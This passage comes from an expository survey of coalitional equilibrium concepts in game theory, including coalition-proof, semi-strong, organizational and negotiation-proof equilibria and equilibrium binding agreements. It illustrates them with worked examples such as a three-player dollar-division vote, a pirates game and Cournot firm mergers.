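The rules of an institution are one possible source of the list. Ali and Liu note that matching theorists look for arrangements that no pair can improve on, and that those who model politics look for policies that a majority prefers to all others. They focus on these groups because two people can share a room without anyone else's consent and a majority can pass a law. But such rules determine which groups have the power to change the outcome, not which groups will manage to agree. In the division game, the rules give every pair the power to decide,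 and no equilibrium exists if the list includes every pair. Shortening the list requires further facts about the players.

Treaties and alliances, which are often public, can supply some of the permissible coalitions. Caskurlu and colleagues mention governments that refuse to deal with a historical enemy even when both would benefit, which is a good reason to leave that pair off the list. They also mention governments that join their allies in sanctions even when this badly hurts them. A list cannot represent the sanctions case, because a permissible coalition deviates only when its members gain, so one would have to change the payoffs.

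The most natural basis for the list of permissible coalitions is who can communicate with whom. In *How Communication Links Influence Coalition Bargaining*, Bolton, Chatterjee and McGinn (2003) had people negotiate in groups of three and varied who could talk to whom. The links strongly influenced the results, which supports basing the list on them. But the results did not always match the predictions of existing theory, so knowing who can talk to whom is not enough to say which coalitions will form.

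Communication may not produce a fixed list of permissible coalitions. Caskurlu and colleagues consider players who can pass messages only along a network. If player 1 can reach player 3 only through player 2, then player 2 will probably withhold a proposal that would hurt player 2 and pass on a harmless one. Whether {1, 3} can deviate then depends on what the pair wants to do, which a fixed list of coalitions cannot represent.

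To show that a profile is stable, an analyst needs to be right only that the coalitions left off the list cannot coordinate, since one of them might otherwise upset it. Showing that no other profile is stable also requires being right that the listed coalitions can coordinate. In the division game, giving player 2 everything is stable for every list that omits {1, 3}. An analyst who is sure that players 1 and 3 cannot coordinate, but unsure about the other pairs, can say that this division would last if it came about. To predict that it will come about, the analyst must also be confident that both {1, 2} and {2, 3} can coordinate.

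*Coalitional Stability in a Class of Social Interactions Games* (Konishi, Le Breton and Weber, 2026) instead lets the list of permissible coalitions depend on current play. In a weak landscape equilibrium, players may move together only if they all now choose the same action and all switch to the same new one. In one example, three players start on separate actions a, b and c, where each gets 0. Players 1 and 2 could both gain by joining player 3 on c, but player 3 would then leave, players 1 and 2 would go back one after the other, and player 3 would return to c. The game has no strong equilibrium. Under the weak landscape rule, players 1 and 2 cannot move together because they start on different actions, so the starting profile is stable.

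In the division game, this rule gives an answer that none of the fixed lists gave. No unanimous vote is stable, because any two players are making the same proposal and may switch together, and some pair always gains by doing so. But suppose players 1 and 2 propose an even split between themselves while player 3 proposes to take everything. This profile is stable, because only players 1 and 2 may move as a pair, they already have the whole dollar, and neither would gain by joining player 3's proposal alone. The same holds for any two winners. It is also stable for each player to propose taking the whole dollar, although nobody then gets anything. No two proposals match, so no pair may move, and a player who joins someone else's proposal alone still gets nothing. The rule therefore predicts that either some pair will share the dollar or the dollar will be lost.

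People who already act alike may plausibly find it easier to move together, as members of an alliance might. But Konishi and colleagues choose their restrictions because they preserve a potential function, a single quantity that rises with every permitted move, and this guarantees an equilibrium in the games they study. Caskurlu and colleagues also say that restricting coalitions can help to obtain existence results, although they motivate each shape with examples from life as well. A restriction that makes the mathematics work does not necessarily describe well who can cooperate, and the objection that the list is ad hoc is strongest where convenience is the main reason for it.

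Finally, the players may want to change the list themselves. If only players 1 and 2 can coordinate, they share the dollar in some proportion. If player 2 also becomes able to coordinate with player 3, player 2 gets everything. If player 1 does so instead, player 1 gets everything. Player 3 gets nothing in either case. Players 1 and 2 therefore each have a reason to seek out player 3 and to stop the other from doing the same. A fixed list suits states bound by treaties that change slowly better than it suits three people who can easily contact one another.

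## Any coalition may deviate, but only by agreements its members would keep

Listing the permissible coalitions requires evidence about who can coordinate with whom, which is often missing. Bernheim and colleagues restrict the deviations instead of the coalitions. They consider players who can discuss their strategies freely but cannot make binding commitments. Any coalition may form, but its joint deviation counts only if the members would carry it out without enforcement. That depends on the payoffs, which are already part of the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, mutual defection is stable because each player would break an agreement to cooperate.

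### The recursive definition

The idea looks circular, because a deviation is credible only if no credible further deviation upsets it. Bernheim and colleagues escape the circle by assuming that only members of the deviating coalition can deviate again, in smaller groups. Each round then involves fewer players than the last, so the definition can start with one player and build up:

1. In a game with one player, a strategy is coalition-proof if no other strategy pays that player more.
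2. Suppose the term already has a meaning for every game with fewer than n players. In a game with n players, take a profile s and a coalition S that leaves somebody out. If the outsiders keep to s, a smaller game remains for the members of S. The profile s is self-enforcing if, for every such S, the members' part of s is coalition-proof in their smaller game.
3. The profile s is coalition-proof if it is self-enforcing and no other self-enforcing profile gives every player strictly more.

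With two players, the self-enforcing profiles are the Nash equilibria, so a Nash equilibrium is coalition-proof unless both players prefer another Nash equilibrium. With three players, a Nash equilibrium is self-enforcing if, when any one player's strategy is fixed, the other two cannot move to an equilibrium of their two-player game that both prefer. Every strong equilibrium is coalition-proof, because it leaves no coalition a profitable deviation, credible or not, and every coalition-proof equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.

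The restriction gives the Prisoner's Dilemma an equilibrium, but it does not help in the vote on dividing a dollar. Suppose all three players propose the same division and two of them agree on a new one that gives both more. If either of the two goes back to the old proposal, the old division wins and that player loses the gain. If either proposes anything else, no division has a majority. Both therefore keep the agreement, so no unanimous vote is coalition-proof. Ambrus calls this game a classic example in which equilibrium concepts for coalitions give no answer.

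### A game in which the worse equilibrium survives

Kamihigashi, Keskin and Sağlam (2017), in *Organizational Refinements of Nash Equilibrium*, give a three-player game that separates the concepts. Each player chooses x or y, and the payoffs are:

| | Player 3 chooses x | Player 3 chooses y |
|---|---|---|
| **Players 1 and 2 both choose x** | 1, 1, 1 | 3, 3, 0 |
| **Players 1 and 2 both choose y** | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
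| **Players 1 and 2 choose differently** | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The game has two Nash equilibria in pure strategies. In one, everyone chooses x and gets 1, and in the other, everyone chooses y and gets 2. Neither is strong, because all three players would leave the first for the second, and players 1 and 2 would leave the second to get 3 each.

The recursive definition selects the equilibrium that pays 1. Suppose everyone chooses y, which pays 2 each. With player 3's choice fixed, players 1 and 2 have another equilibrium between themselves that pays them 3 each. Only this better equilibrium is coalition-proof for the pair, so the profile in which everyone chooses y is not self-enforcing. When everyone chooses x, no pair has a better equilibrium of its own, so that profile is self-enforcing. All three would prefer the outcome that pays 2, but the definition excludes this deviation because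 players 1 and 2 would then abandon it.

Randomising makes no difference. If player 3 chooses x with probability r, players 1 and 2 each expect 3 − 2r when both choose x and 2 − 2r when both choose y, so they are better off by 1 with x whatever player 3 does. Player 3 can foresee this and also chooses x.

Free discussion leaves everyone with half of what they could have because, by assumption, players 1 and 2 cannot promise to forgo a joint gain. If they could make that promise, all three would choose y.

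### Two simpler tests of a deviation

The recursion requires checking subgroups of subgroups. Two other concepts let any coalition deviate but stop after one check, of single members only.

A profile is a semi-strong equilibrium if no coalition has a profitable deviation that is also a Nash equilibrium among its members, with the outsiders' strategies fixed. A profile is a near-strong equilibrium if, after any profitable deviation by a coalition, some member would want to switch back alone to their old strategy. Near-strong equilibrium is stricter. More deviations count against a profile, because members need only be unwilling to return to their old strategies, even if some would gain by switching alone to another strategy. Every strong equilibrium is near-strong, every near-strong equilibrium is semi-strong, and every semi-strong equilibrium is coalition-proof.

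*Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2023) illustrates the semi-strong test with three pirates who share 300 coins. Each may cooperate or defect. If exactly two defect, they take 150 each and the third gets nothing. Otherwise each pirate gets 100. Cooperation by all three is a Nash equilibrium, but it is not semi-strong, because two pirates can gain by defecting together and neither would then gain by switching back alone.

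Now suppose each pirate can also betray. If exactly two pirates do not cooperate and one betrays while the other defects, the betrayer kills the defector and takes all 300 coins. If both betray, they kill each other and the third pirate gets everything. A pirate whose partner plans to defect now does better by betraying, so the pact to defect is no longer an equilibrium between the two, and cooperation by all three is semi-strong. It is still not near-strong, because the near-strong test leaves out the temptation to betray, and a pirate who has agreed to defect for 150 coins would not switch back to cooperating for 100.

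Giving people more ways to cheat each other can thus protect an equilibrium against joint deviations. Geffner and Tennenholtz prove that a designer can make any Nash equilibrium of a game with bounded payoffs semi-strong by adding actions that nobody uses in that equilibrium. If the equilibrium is in pure strategies, one extra action per player is enough. The extra action works like a report to the authorities. If somebody has departed from the equilibrium and one other player reports it, the reporter earns a reward and only those who departed lose by it.

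In the three-player game with payoffs of 1, 2 and 3, neither Nash equilibrium is semi-strong. All three players can agree to move from the equilibrium with 1 each to the one with 2 each, and no single player would leave the new profile. Players 1 and 2 can then agree to deviate from that second equilibrium, and neither would break their agreement alone. Coalition-proofness assumes that any subgroup of deviators can meet again, while semi-strong equilibrium assumes that members can break the agreement only one at a time. The semi-strong assumption suits a group that agrees on a plan and then disperses.

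### Players who belong to several coalitions

Kamihigashi and colleagues trace the trouble in such games to players who should act differently as members of different coalitions. They call the conflict vertical when one coalition contains the other. In the game above, player 1 should choose y as a member of the whole group and x as a member of the pair {1, 2}. Coalition-proofness resolves vertical conflicts in favour of the smaller group.

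Coalition-proofness does not remove horizontal conflicts, which arise between two coalitions that overlap without one containing the other. In one three-player game, players 1 and 2 have three strategies each and player 3 has two. There are three Nash equilibria, with payoffs (6, 6, 2), (1, 5, 8) and (5, 1, 8). At the last of these, player 2 could gain by deviating with player 1 or with player 3, but the two deviations require player 2 to play different strategies. Each equilibrium is open to credible deviations by two of the three pairs, so none is coalition-proof.

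One remedy is to permit only coalitions that form an organization. An organization starts with every player alone and then merges players into larger groups, which always gives a laminar family, meaning that any two groups are either disjoint or nested. At an organizational equilibrium, no group in the organization can move to a joint strategy that all its members prefer and that the smaller groups inside it would keep.

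Here are the answers for the three-player game under two organizations, each of which also includes every single player and the group of all three:

- *Players 2 and 3 form a group.* The equilibrium in which everyone gets 2 is now stable, because players 1 and 2 cannot coordinate as a pair. The other equilibrium is not, because all three players can move to the better one and the pair {2, 3} has no reason to leave it. The only equilibrium in pure strategies pays 2, 2, 2.
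- *Players 1 and 2 form a group.* They would leave the better equilibrium to get 3 each, so it is unstable, and the whole group cannot move there either. The only equilibrium pays 1, 1, 1, which is the coalition-proof answer.

If the organization contains only the single players and the group of all three, the equilibrium is 2, 2, 2. Adding the pair {1, 2} changes it to 1, 1, 1, so allowing another coalition has created a new equilibrium. This cannot happen under Laraki's definition, where an extra coalition can only rule out profiles. When deviations must be credible, an extra coalition can also stop a larger coalition's deviation from being credible, so a profile that the larger coalition would have ruled out can remain an equilibrium.

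In the game with horizontal conflicts, the organization decides which Nash equilibrium survives:

| Pair that can coordinate | Payoffs at the only organizational equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Players 1 and 2 | 6, 6, 2 |
| Players 2 and 3 | 1, 5, 8 |
| Players 1 and 3 | 5, 1, 8 |

The player left out of the pair always gets less than in either of the other two equilibria. Kamihigashi and colleagues take the organization as given and concede that this may seem ad hoc. Their approach also excludes many real arrangements, because no player may belong to two overlapping groups. They give the example of a phone maker and a network operator, who would fit only if their contract stopped each from making deals with third parties without the other.

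Every strong equilibrium is an organizational equilibrium for every organization, but some games have no organizational equilibrium. In one example, the only Nash equilibrium gives each of three players a payoff of 1, but players 1 and 2 can change strategies together to get 2 each, leaving player 3 with 0. If players 1 and 2 form a group, no outcome is stable. Kamihigashi and colleagues prove existence for games with strategic complementarities, in which a higher strategy by one player makes higher strategies more attractive to the others. They also assume that each player's payoff responds in a consistent direction to the strategies of people outside the player's groups.

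### Restricting coalitions and deviations together

Shinohara (2020), in *Coalitional equilibria in non-cooperative games with strategic substitutes*, restricts both coalitions, as Laraki does, and deviations, as Bernheim and colleagues do. The analyst specifies the feasible coalitions and, for each of them at each profile, the joint strategies to which it may move. A profile is an equilibrium if no feasible coalition has a feasible deviation that makes all its members strictly better off.

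Shinohara requires that single players can always deviate to any strategy, so every equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. Different choices for larger coalitions then give the familiar concepts:

| Concept | Feasible coalitions | Feasible deviations for larger coalitions |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | Single players | None |
| Strong | All | Any |
| Near-strong | All | Those from which no member would switch back alone |
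| Semi-strong | All | Nash equilibria among the deviators |
| Coalition-proof | All | Self-enforcing in the recursive sense |
| Nash equilibria that no other Nash equilibrium beats for everyone | Single players and the group of all players | Nash equilibria |

The framework also lets us prove results about many concepts at once. Shinohara does this for games in which strategies are numbers and each player's payoff depends only on their own strategy and an index of the others' strategies, such as their total. The games have strategic substitutes, meaning that a player's best strategy never rises when the index rises. They also have monotone externalities, meaning that a rise in the index either never hurts anyone or never helps anyone. Examples include Cournot oligopoly, in which firms choose how much to produce for a common market, and games in which people choose how much to give to a public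 good.

Suppose a coalition may move only to Nash equilibria among its members. Shinohara proves that the equilibria of these games are then exactly the Nash equilibria, no matter which larger coalitions are feasible.

The proof is easiest to follow with firms. Suppose some firms leave a Nash equilibrium for a joint plan that benefits them all and that each would keep. Each firm was already choosing its best output given its rivals' output, so it can gain only if its rivals' total output falls. Some firm in the coalition must therefore cut its output. But that firm's rivals also produce less in total, and with strategic substitutes its best output is then at least as high as before. It would not keep to the cut, which contradicts the assumption.

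So the Nash equilibria in these games are safe against every cartel that cannot enforce its agreements. But if there are several Nash equilibria, neither coalition-proof nor semi-strong equilibrium helps to choose among them. This matters for applied work because *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria II* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1987) uses Cournot oligopoly as one of its first applications.

The weaker test, that no member would switch back, can narrow the set of equilibria. In Shinohara's example, two players each choose a number from 0 to 5.6, and the Nash equilibria are all the pairs that add up to 10. At (5, 5) each player gets 6. If both drop to 0, each gets 10, and a player who switched back alone to 5 would get about 9.89. The joint move passes the test, so (5, 5) is not near-strong. At (4.4, 5.6) the same move fails, because player 2 would get about 10.02 by switching back to 5.6. No other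 joint move passes either, so (4.4, 5.6) is near-strong.

By this calculation, a Nash equilibrium survives only if one player's number is above 5.5. The test rejects the equal outcome and keeps the most lopsided ones, for reasons that have little to do with how people cooperate. Both players would also break the agreement to choose 0, since either could get 10.02 by choosing 5.6 while the other kept to it. Shinohara thinks a credible deviation must at least be stable against such breaches, and doubts that a test without this requirement describes natural behaviour. Even the weaker test keeps every Nash equilibrium under a somewhat stronger version of strategic substitutes.

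### Deals with outsiders

In all the recursive concepts, only members of a deviating coalition may deviate further. Xue (1999), in *Negotiation-Proof Nash Equilibrium*, objects to this restriction, known as nestedness. Xue gives a three-player game with two pure Nash equilibria, whose payoffs are (2, 2, 1) and (1, 4, 1). Players 1 and 2 can leave the first for a profile with payoffs (3, 3, 0), and neither would then change strategy alone, so the first equilibrium is not coalition-proof. But player 3 now gets 0 and can do better by changing strategy, which leads to (1, 4, 1). Foreseeing that it would end up with 1 instead of 2, player 1 would not join the deviation.

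The same objection applies to the game in which everyone chooses x or y. Players 1 and 2 can upset the better equilibrium by deviating together, which raises their payoffs from 2 each to 3 each. Player 3 would then switch to x, and all three would get 1. If player 3 can respond in time, players 1 and 2 end up worse off than if they had not deviated.

Whether player 3 can respond depends on how the players communicate. If two players agree in secret and everyone then acts at once, player 3 learns of the agreement too late to respond, so it is reasonable to hold the outsiders' strategies fixed. In open negotiations, the outsiders can respond. But secrecy does not fully justify nestedness, because a deviator could still make a secret deal with an outsider.

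Xue reviews several replies:

- Chakravorti and Kahn let some of the deviators approach outsiders who know nothing of the first agreement. The outsiders join only if any action that would hurt one of them would also hurt one of the people inviting them.
- Arce reverses the restriction, so that coalitions can only grow. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma then becomes possible, but only because a coalition, once formed, never breaks up.
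- Greenberg lets any coalition object in public to any proposal. Some of the resulting agreements are not Nash equilibria, so they need binding contracts.

Xue's own concept, negotiation-proof equilibrium, also lets any coalition object in public, but the final agreement must be a Nash equilibrium. Coalitions look ahead to where a chain of objections will end. A Nash equilibrium fails only if some coalition can start a chain that leads to another negotiation-proof equilibrium its members prefer. Xue proves that if a game has finitely many Nash equilibria and one of them is better for everyone than all the others, it is the only negotiation-proof one. In the game with two pure equilibria, the only negotiation-proof equilibrium is therefore 2, 2, 2 if players use only pure strategies, which reverses the result under coalition-proofness.

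Foresight also matters inside a coalition. In an example that Xue takes from Chwe, players 1 and 2 could leave an equilibrium where everyone gets 2 for a profile where they each get 3. Player 1 would then switch again, raising both their payoffs to 4. The recursive definition rules out the original move because player 1 would not stick to it, even though the second switch helps player 2. Xue agrees that the players should stay where they are, but because player 2 could respond to that switch by changing strategy too, getting 5 and leaving player 1 with nothing.

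### Agreements to avoid strategies

Ambrus objects that coalition-proofness places "debatable restrictions" on agreements and still fails to guarantee an equilibrium. Ambrus's alternative, coalitional rationalizability, lets a coalition agree only to avoid certain strategies, instead of requiring it to agree on one exact plan. Such an agreement is credible if every member expects a higher payoff when the others keep it than they could expect from playing any strategy it excludes. This must hold for every belief a member might have about what outsiders will do, with that belief the same in both cases.

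The procedure starts with all strategies and removes those that some coalition would credibly agree to avoid. It repeats this with the remaining strategies until no coalition wants to remove any more. In every finite game, at least one Nash equilibrium survives, and the order of removal does not affect the result. Every strong equilibrium also survives.

In the vote between A, B and the status quo, with a small cost of voting, no pure equilibrium is strong once voters can randomise. Coalitional rationalizability still gives a clear prediction. Voter 3 never votes for A, because A is voter 3's worst result and voting is costly. Voters 1 and 2 then know that they each get 2 − c if both vote for A and at most 1 from any other strategy, so they both vote for A, and voter 3 stays at home. The joint deviation that upset this equilibrium earlier required voter 3 to vote for A some of the time, which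 the first step rules out.

In another version of the division game, Ambrus gives each player an extra $100 if every proposal gives all three at least a quarter of the dollar. The game still has no coalition-proof equilibrium, because the players disagree about the remaining quarter. But they all gain by avoiding proposals that would lose the reward, and coalitional rationalizability removes exactly those proposals. It does not predict how they will divide the dollar, which seems right given their conflict.

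In the game where everyone chooses x or y, coalitional rationalizability agrees with coalition-proofness. Players 1 and 2 do better with x than with y whatever they believe about player 3, so they drop y. Player 3 then drops it too, and everyone gets 1. Ambrus compares a similar case to the Prisoner's Dilemma, except that a pair cannot commit to ignoring a shared gain, rather than individuals being unable to commit to ignoring their own.

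The two concepts can also contradict each other. In another of Ambrus's games, three players have three strategies each, and the only coalition-proof equilibrium is for everyone to play their third. All three players would prefer any outcome in which nobody plays their third strategy. But they have no stable plan for what to do instead, so abandoning the equilibrium is not credible under the recursive definition. Under coalitional rationalizability, they can agree to avoid their third strategies and leave the rest open. Ambrus's prediction is more plausible here, because people can agree that an option is bad before they settle on a replacement.

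Coalitional rationalizability does not assume that players predict each other correctly, so its predictions can be very imprecise. In one two-player game with a single Nash equilibrium, it rules out no strategies.

### What people do after talking

Moreno and Wooders tested these ideas in the laboratory in *An Experimental Study of Communication and Coordination in Noncooperative Games* (1998). Their subjects talked in ordinary conversation and then played a simple game. The subjects coordinated and their choices were correlated, contrary to Nash's assumption that players choose independently. In an earlier version, *An Experimental Study of Communication and Cooperation in Noncooperative Games* (1995), statistical tests rejected Nash equilibrium, while the game's coalition-proof equilibrium explained the data once they allowed for errors.

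This is direct evidence against considering only single-player deviations when people can talk. It also supports Moreno and Wooders's earlier version of coalition-proofness, in which coalition members may correlate their strategies. But the evidence comes from one simple game, and the fit depends on the allowance for errors.

There is evidence that talk helps people coordinate, but Aumann argued in 1990 that they might not keep every agreement that is a Nash equilibrium. Suppose two players get 9 each if both choose a risky action and 7 each if both choose a safe one. If they choose differently, the risky player gets 0 and the safe player gets 8. Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria, and the risky one is coalition-proof. But a player who intends to play safe gets 8 instead of 7 if the other takes the risk, so even that player has a reason to promise to take it. The promise is therefore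 not evidence of what the player will do.

Such promises have worked better in experiments than this argument suggests. Ambrus cites work by Cooper and colleagues and by Charness in which talking before certain coordination games made people more likely to reach the outcome best for everyone. Two-way talk may help more than one-way talk.

These findings make the three-player game a natural test of the recursive definition. Coalition-proofness predicts that players who can talk freely, including in pairs, will end up with 1 each, although another equilibrium gives them 2 each. If they reached the better equilibrium instead, players 1 and 2 would have either passed up a credible gain of 1 each or expected player 3 to find out and respond.

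## Blocks of a partition as the players, and agreements inside them

Coalition-proofness suits players whose promises nobody can enforce. Merged firms differ because a single management decides what all of them do. A separate line of work models such groups by dividing the players into blocks, letting the members of each block sign a binding agreement, and treating the blocks as the players of a new game.

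### A second meaning of "coalitional equilibrium"

Given a partition of the players, a strategy profile is an equilibrium between blocks if no block can make its members better off by changing their strategies while the other blocks keep theirs. Ray and Vohra (1997), in *Equilibrium Binding Agreements*, call this the best response property, because each block responds to the others as a single player does in a Nash equilibrium. The condition is Nash equilibrium when every player forms a separate block, and Pareto efficiency when one block contains everybody.

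Gavan, like Laraki, calls such a profile a coalitional equilibrium. Finus, von Mouche and Rundshagen also use the term in *On Uniqueness of Coalitional Equilibria*, but their blocks are "meta-players" that maximise the sum of their members' payoffs, which makes sense when members can pay one another.

If a deviation must help every member, the first version is Laraki's definition with whole blocks as the only permissible coalitions. But Laraki's coalitions are groups that might form to deviate from a profile, and in Laraki's partition case smaller groups inside a block may deviate too. Here each block has already formed, and its members have given up the right to act alone. An equilibrium between blocks therefore need not be a Nash equilibrium, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma when only the pair may deviate.

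Laraki takes the permissible coalitions as given, while economists who work with blocks usually want to predict which blocks will form. They compare the players' payoffs under each partition, which is easiest if each partition has only one equilibrium. Finus and colleagues prove that each partition does have only one in many models of public goods and Cournot oligopoly.

The idea of cooperation within groups and competition between them is older than either use of the name. Ichiishi (1981), in *A Social Coalitional Equilibrium Existence Lemma*, modelled a society whose members can form coalitions but are still affected by what outsiders do. The resulting "social coalitional equilibrium" draws on the idea behind strong equilibrium. In Zhao's (1990) hybrid solution, the partition is fixed and each block plays a core solution of the game its members face given the outsiders' strategies, so no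 group inside the block can secure more for all its members. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with one block, this rules out the profile where player 1 cooperates and player 2 defects, because player 1 can secure more by defecting, but it allows mutual cooperation. Crettez, Nessah and Tazdaït (2022), in *On the strong hybrid solution of an n-person game*, propose a stricter version, which they also describe as a notion of coalitional equilibrium.

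### Binding agreements and the threat to walk out

Every member must consent to a binding agreement, so its terms depend on what each group could get by refusing, which depends on what everyone else would then do. Zhao's test assumes that the other members of the block would respond in the way that hurts the group most, and strong equilibrium assumes that outsiders would not change their strategies. Ray and Vohra reject both assumptions. In their account, all the players start in one block, and any group may break away to form its own block but cannot rejoin. The players in each block then choose their strategies together, as a best response to the other blocks.

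The definition starts with the partition in which every player is alone. No block can break up further, so the binding agreements are the Nash equilibria. For a coarser partition, suppose the binding agreements for every finer one are already known. A profile is then an equilibrium binding agreement if it is an equilibrium between blocks and no group can leave its block in a way that leads to a finer partition with a binding agreement that gives every member of the group a higher payoff.

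Sometimes the group can reach the partition it wants only if others break away too, and it cannot order them to do so. If some of these others stay where they are, the resulting partition must have no binding agreement of its own, and at least one group among them must gain by completing the break-up. The prediction for the whole game is an agreement among all the players if one exists, and otherwise an agreement for the next finer level of partitions that has one.

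In the Prisoner's Dilemma with pure strategies, the only binding agreement for the pair is mutual cooperation, which gives each player 3. A player who leaves the agreement ends up at mutual defection with a payoff of 1, which is still better than the 0 that the cooperator would get from an agreement where only one player cooperates. Coalition-proofness, which lets a player break a promise that the other still keeps, selects mutual defection.

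Under this definition, a group that leaves only has to prefer one of the binding agreements that could follow. Suppose a two-player game has Nash equilibria with payoffs (5, 1) and (1, 5), and the players could agree on something better than either equilibrium but cannot both get 5. Each may then hold out for 5, and no efficient agreement survives. Ray and Vohra do not count such cases as serious evidence of inefficiency, because the result depends on both players being optimistic at once. *Equilibrium binding agreements under diverse behavioral assumptions* (Diamantoudi, 2003) defines three variants of the concept with different assumptions about behaviour.

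### Three firms that may merge

Ray and Vohra (1999) illustrate the reasoning in *A Theory of Endogenous Coalition Structures* with three Cournot firms. The price is 1 − Q, where Q is total output, and production costs nothing. A block whose rivals produce R in total earns q(1 − R − q) from an output of q, so its best output is (1 − R)/2. With m blocks, each therefore produces 1/(m + 1), the price is also 1/(m + 1), and each block earns 1/(m + 1)², however many firms it contains.

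| Blocks | Profit per block | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate firms | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| A merged pair and an outsider | 1/9 | 1/18 in the pair, 1/9 for the outsider |
| All three merged | 1/4 | 1/12 |

Suppose all three have merged and share the profit equally. A firm that leaves would earn 1/9 instead of 1/12 if the other two stayed together. But those two would have only 1/9 between them, so however they divided it, one would get at most 1/18 and would leave to earn 1/16. The first firm to leave therefore ends up with 1/16, which is less than 1/12, so the full merger is stable. It is also stable under any unequal division of the profit that gives each firm at least 1/16.

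The answer is different if outsiders do not react. When three separate firms each produce 1/4, each earns 8/128. If two of them cut their joint output from 1/2 to 3/8 while the third stays at 1/4, each of the two earns 9/128. Under Laraki's definition, the Nash equilibrium therefore fails if this pair is allowed to deviate together. Under Ray and Vohra's, the third firm responds by producing more, and each of the two earns only 1/18, about 7/128. Two firms that merged would face that response, because their rival would see the merger.

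With more firms, the ones left behind may not split up completely. Suppose five firms merge and get 1/20 each. If one leaves, the other four get 1/36 each as a single block, but two of them can do better by leaving as a pair. There are then three blocks, and each firm in the two pairs gets 1/32. Both pairs last because a firm that left its partner would get 1/25 only if the other pair stayed together. That pair would split up as well, and all five firms would get 1/36. The firm that left first therefore keeps 1/16, which is more than 1/20, so the full merger fails.

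Ray and Vohra calculate that the full merger is stable with two, three, four or nine firms, but not with five to eight. The full merger survives when the smaller groups that would form after its break-up would themselves break up. The same pattern appears in one of their models of a public good, which everyone enjoys no matter who pays for it. In that model, everyone cooperates only if the number of people is a power of two.

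This contradicts a view that economists often trace to Ronald Coase, that people who have full information and can sign binding agreements will realize every joint gain. Ray and Vohra prove that with at least three players, each with at least three strategies, there is an open set of games in which no binding agreement is efficient, so small changes in the payoffs do not remove the problem. In a simple example from their 1999 paper, three people get 1 each if all of them contribute to a public good. If one leaves, the other two still prefer to contribute together and get 0.25 each, while the one who left gets 2 without contributing. Every agreement among all three gives somebody less than 2, so somebody will leave.

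### How a block divides what it earns

Equilibrium binding agreements usually allow many divisions of a block's profit. Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, choose among them using Nash's bargaining solution, which is a different concept from Nash equilibrium. If two people would get d_1 and d_2 without a deal, the solution picks the feasible payoffs x_1 and x_2 that maximise (x_1 − d_1)(x_2 − d_2). Vohra and Ray extend it to any number of players, who may have different bargaining weights, and maximise only over divisions that no smaller group would reject. They derive this rule from adapted versions of Nash's axioms and one new axiom.

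In a "Nash-in-Nash" equilibrium for a partition, each block chooses its strategies in response to the other blocks and divides its gains by this rule. A partition is viable if it has such an equilibrium. As in the 1997 theory, a recursion that starts with single players determines the threats that groups can make. If a group's departure leaves a partition that is not viable, the group expects the players to end up in one of the coarsest viable partitions that can result from further break-ups.

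An example with unequal costs shows what the rule adds. The price is 10 − Q, and three firms have unit costs of 2, 3 and 4. Pairs are now viable, because the lower-cost firm can produce for both, so a firm that leaves the full merger faces a merged pair. The firms would earn 9, 4 and about 1.78, respectively, by leaving alone. The full merger earns 16, enough to give each firm at least that much. With equal bargaining weights, the firms get 9, 4 and 3.

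If the firms instead matched the threats and split the remaining 1.22 equally, they would get about 9.41, 4.41 and 2.19. Vohra and Ray's rule gives all of the remainder to the weakest firm, because the threats set only minimum payments and the product of the payoffs is largest when the payoffs are as equal as those minimums allow. If the price is 23 − Q and the costs are 1, 3 and 5, the minimums are 64, 36 and 21.78. They add up to 121.78, but the merger earns only 121, so it is not viable.

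The rule also gives an answer in the vote on dividing a dollar, if pairs can bind themselves and a player alone can count on nothing. With equal weights, any pair that formed would split the dollar equally, so a pair can threaten to take only half each. The stable divisions are then those in which two players get half each and the third gets nothing. This depends on every group using the same rule. If player 3 is left with nothing, he would offer player 1 sixty cents to change partners, but the theory treats that offer as not credible, because players 1 and 3 would divide the dollar equally once they formed a pair. If players can sign binding contracts, though, they could presumably commit to the sixty cents before forming the pair.

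### Coalitions that break up but never regroup

The main objection to equilibrium binding agreements is that blocks can only split. A group that leaves its block can never rejoin it or join with players from outside it. Ray and Vohra acknowledge this limit, and the 2025 theory keeps it.

In the public-good example, the ban on regrouping makes the outcome inefficient. After one person leaves, the three together get only 2.5, although they could get 3. The two contributors could offer the leaver 2.1 to come back and keep 0.45 each, and all three would gain. In the three-firm market, the same ban protects the outcome that is efficient for the firms. A firm stays in the merger because leaving would permanently reduce its payoff to 1/16. But three separate firms would have good reason to merge again, and if they could, a firm might lose little by leaving.

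Ray and Vohra reply that regrouping would not settle the matter. The leaver can demand 2.1 only because it has left, and it gives up that advantage by coming back. One of the others, now getting 0.45, could then leave and expect 2. Predicting where this ends requires a model of negotiation over time, which later theories of coalition formation supply. The reply gives good reason not to assume that regrouping restores efficiency, but it does not justify ruling regrouping out. Ruling it out fits agreements that are hard to revive, such as a merger that the firms have unwound, better than it fits talks that can resume the next day.

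*Coalitions, Agreements and Efficiency* (Diamantoudi and Xue, 2002) extends equilibrium binding agreements so that any coalition may form, including one with members from several blocks. This makes efficient agreements easier to reach, but inefficient ones can still arise. Another remedy for inefficiency is to keep the blocks and let them sign further agreements with one another. According to *Efficiency in face of externalities when binding hierarchical agreements are possible*, this can lead to efficient outcomes in the standard Cournot example and in a public-good example relevant to environmental treaties.

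## Rosenthal's effectiveness form: what a coalition can bring about and what outsiders do

Whether the merged firms in Ray and Vohra's market stay together depends on how a firm that leaves expects the other two to react. Laraki's definition holds the outsiders' strategies fixed, so they cannot react. Rosenthal (1972), in *Cooperative games in effectiveness form*, made a coalition's power to change the outcome a separate part of the description of a game. One can then vary the assumption about outsiders and compare the results.

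### Players, outcomes and moves

Later writers took a common model from Rosenthal's article and subsequent work by Joseph Greenberg and Michael Chwe. In the version presented in *Dynamic coalitional equilibrium* (Vartiainen, 2011), a game consists of a set N of players, a set X of outcomes, each player's ranking of the outcomes, and an effectiveness relation. For each coalition S and outcome x, the relation gives the set F_S(x) of outcomes that S can put in place of x. A coalition can always keep x.

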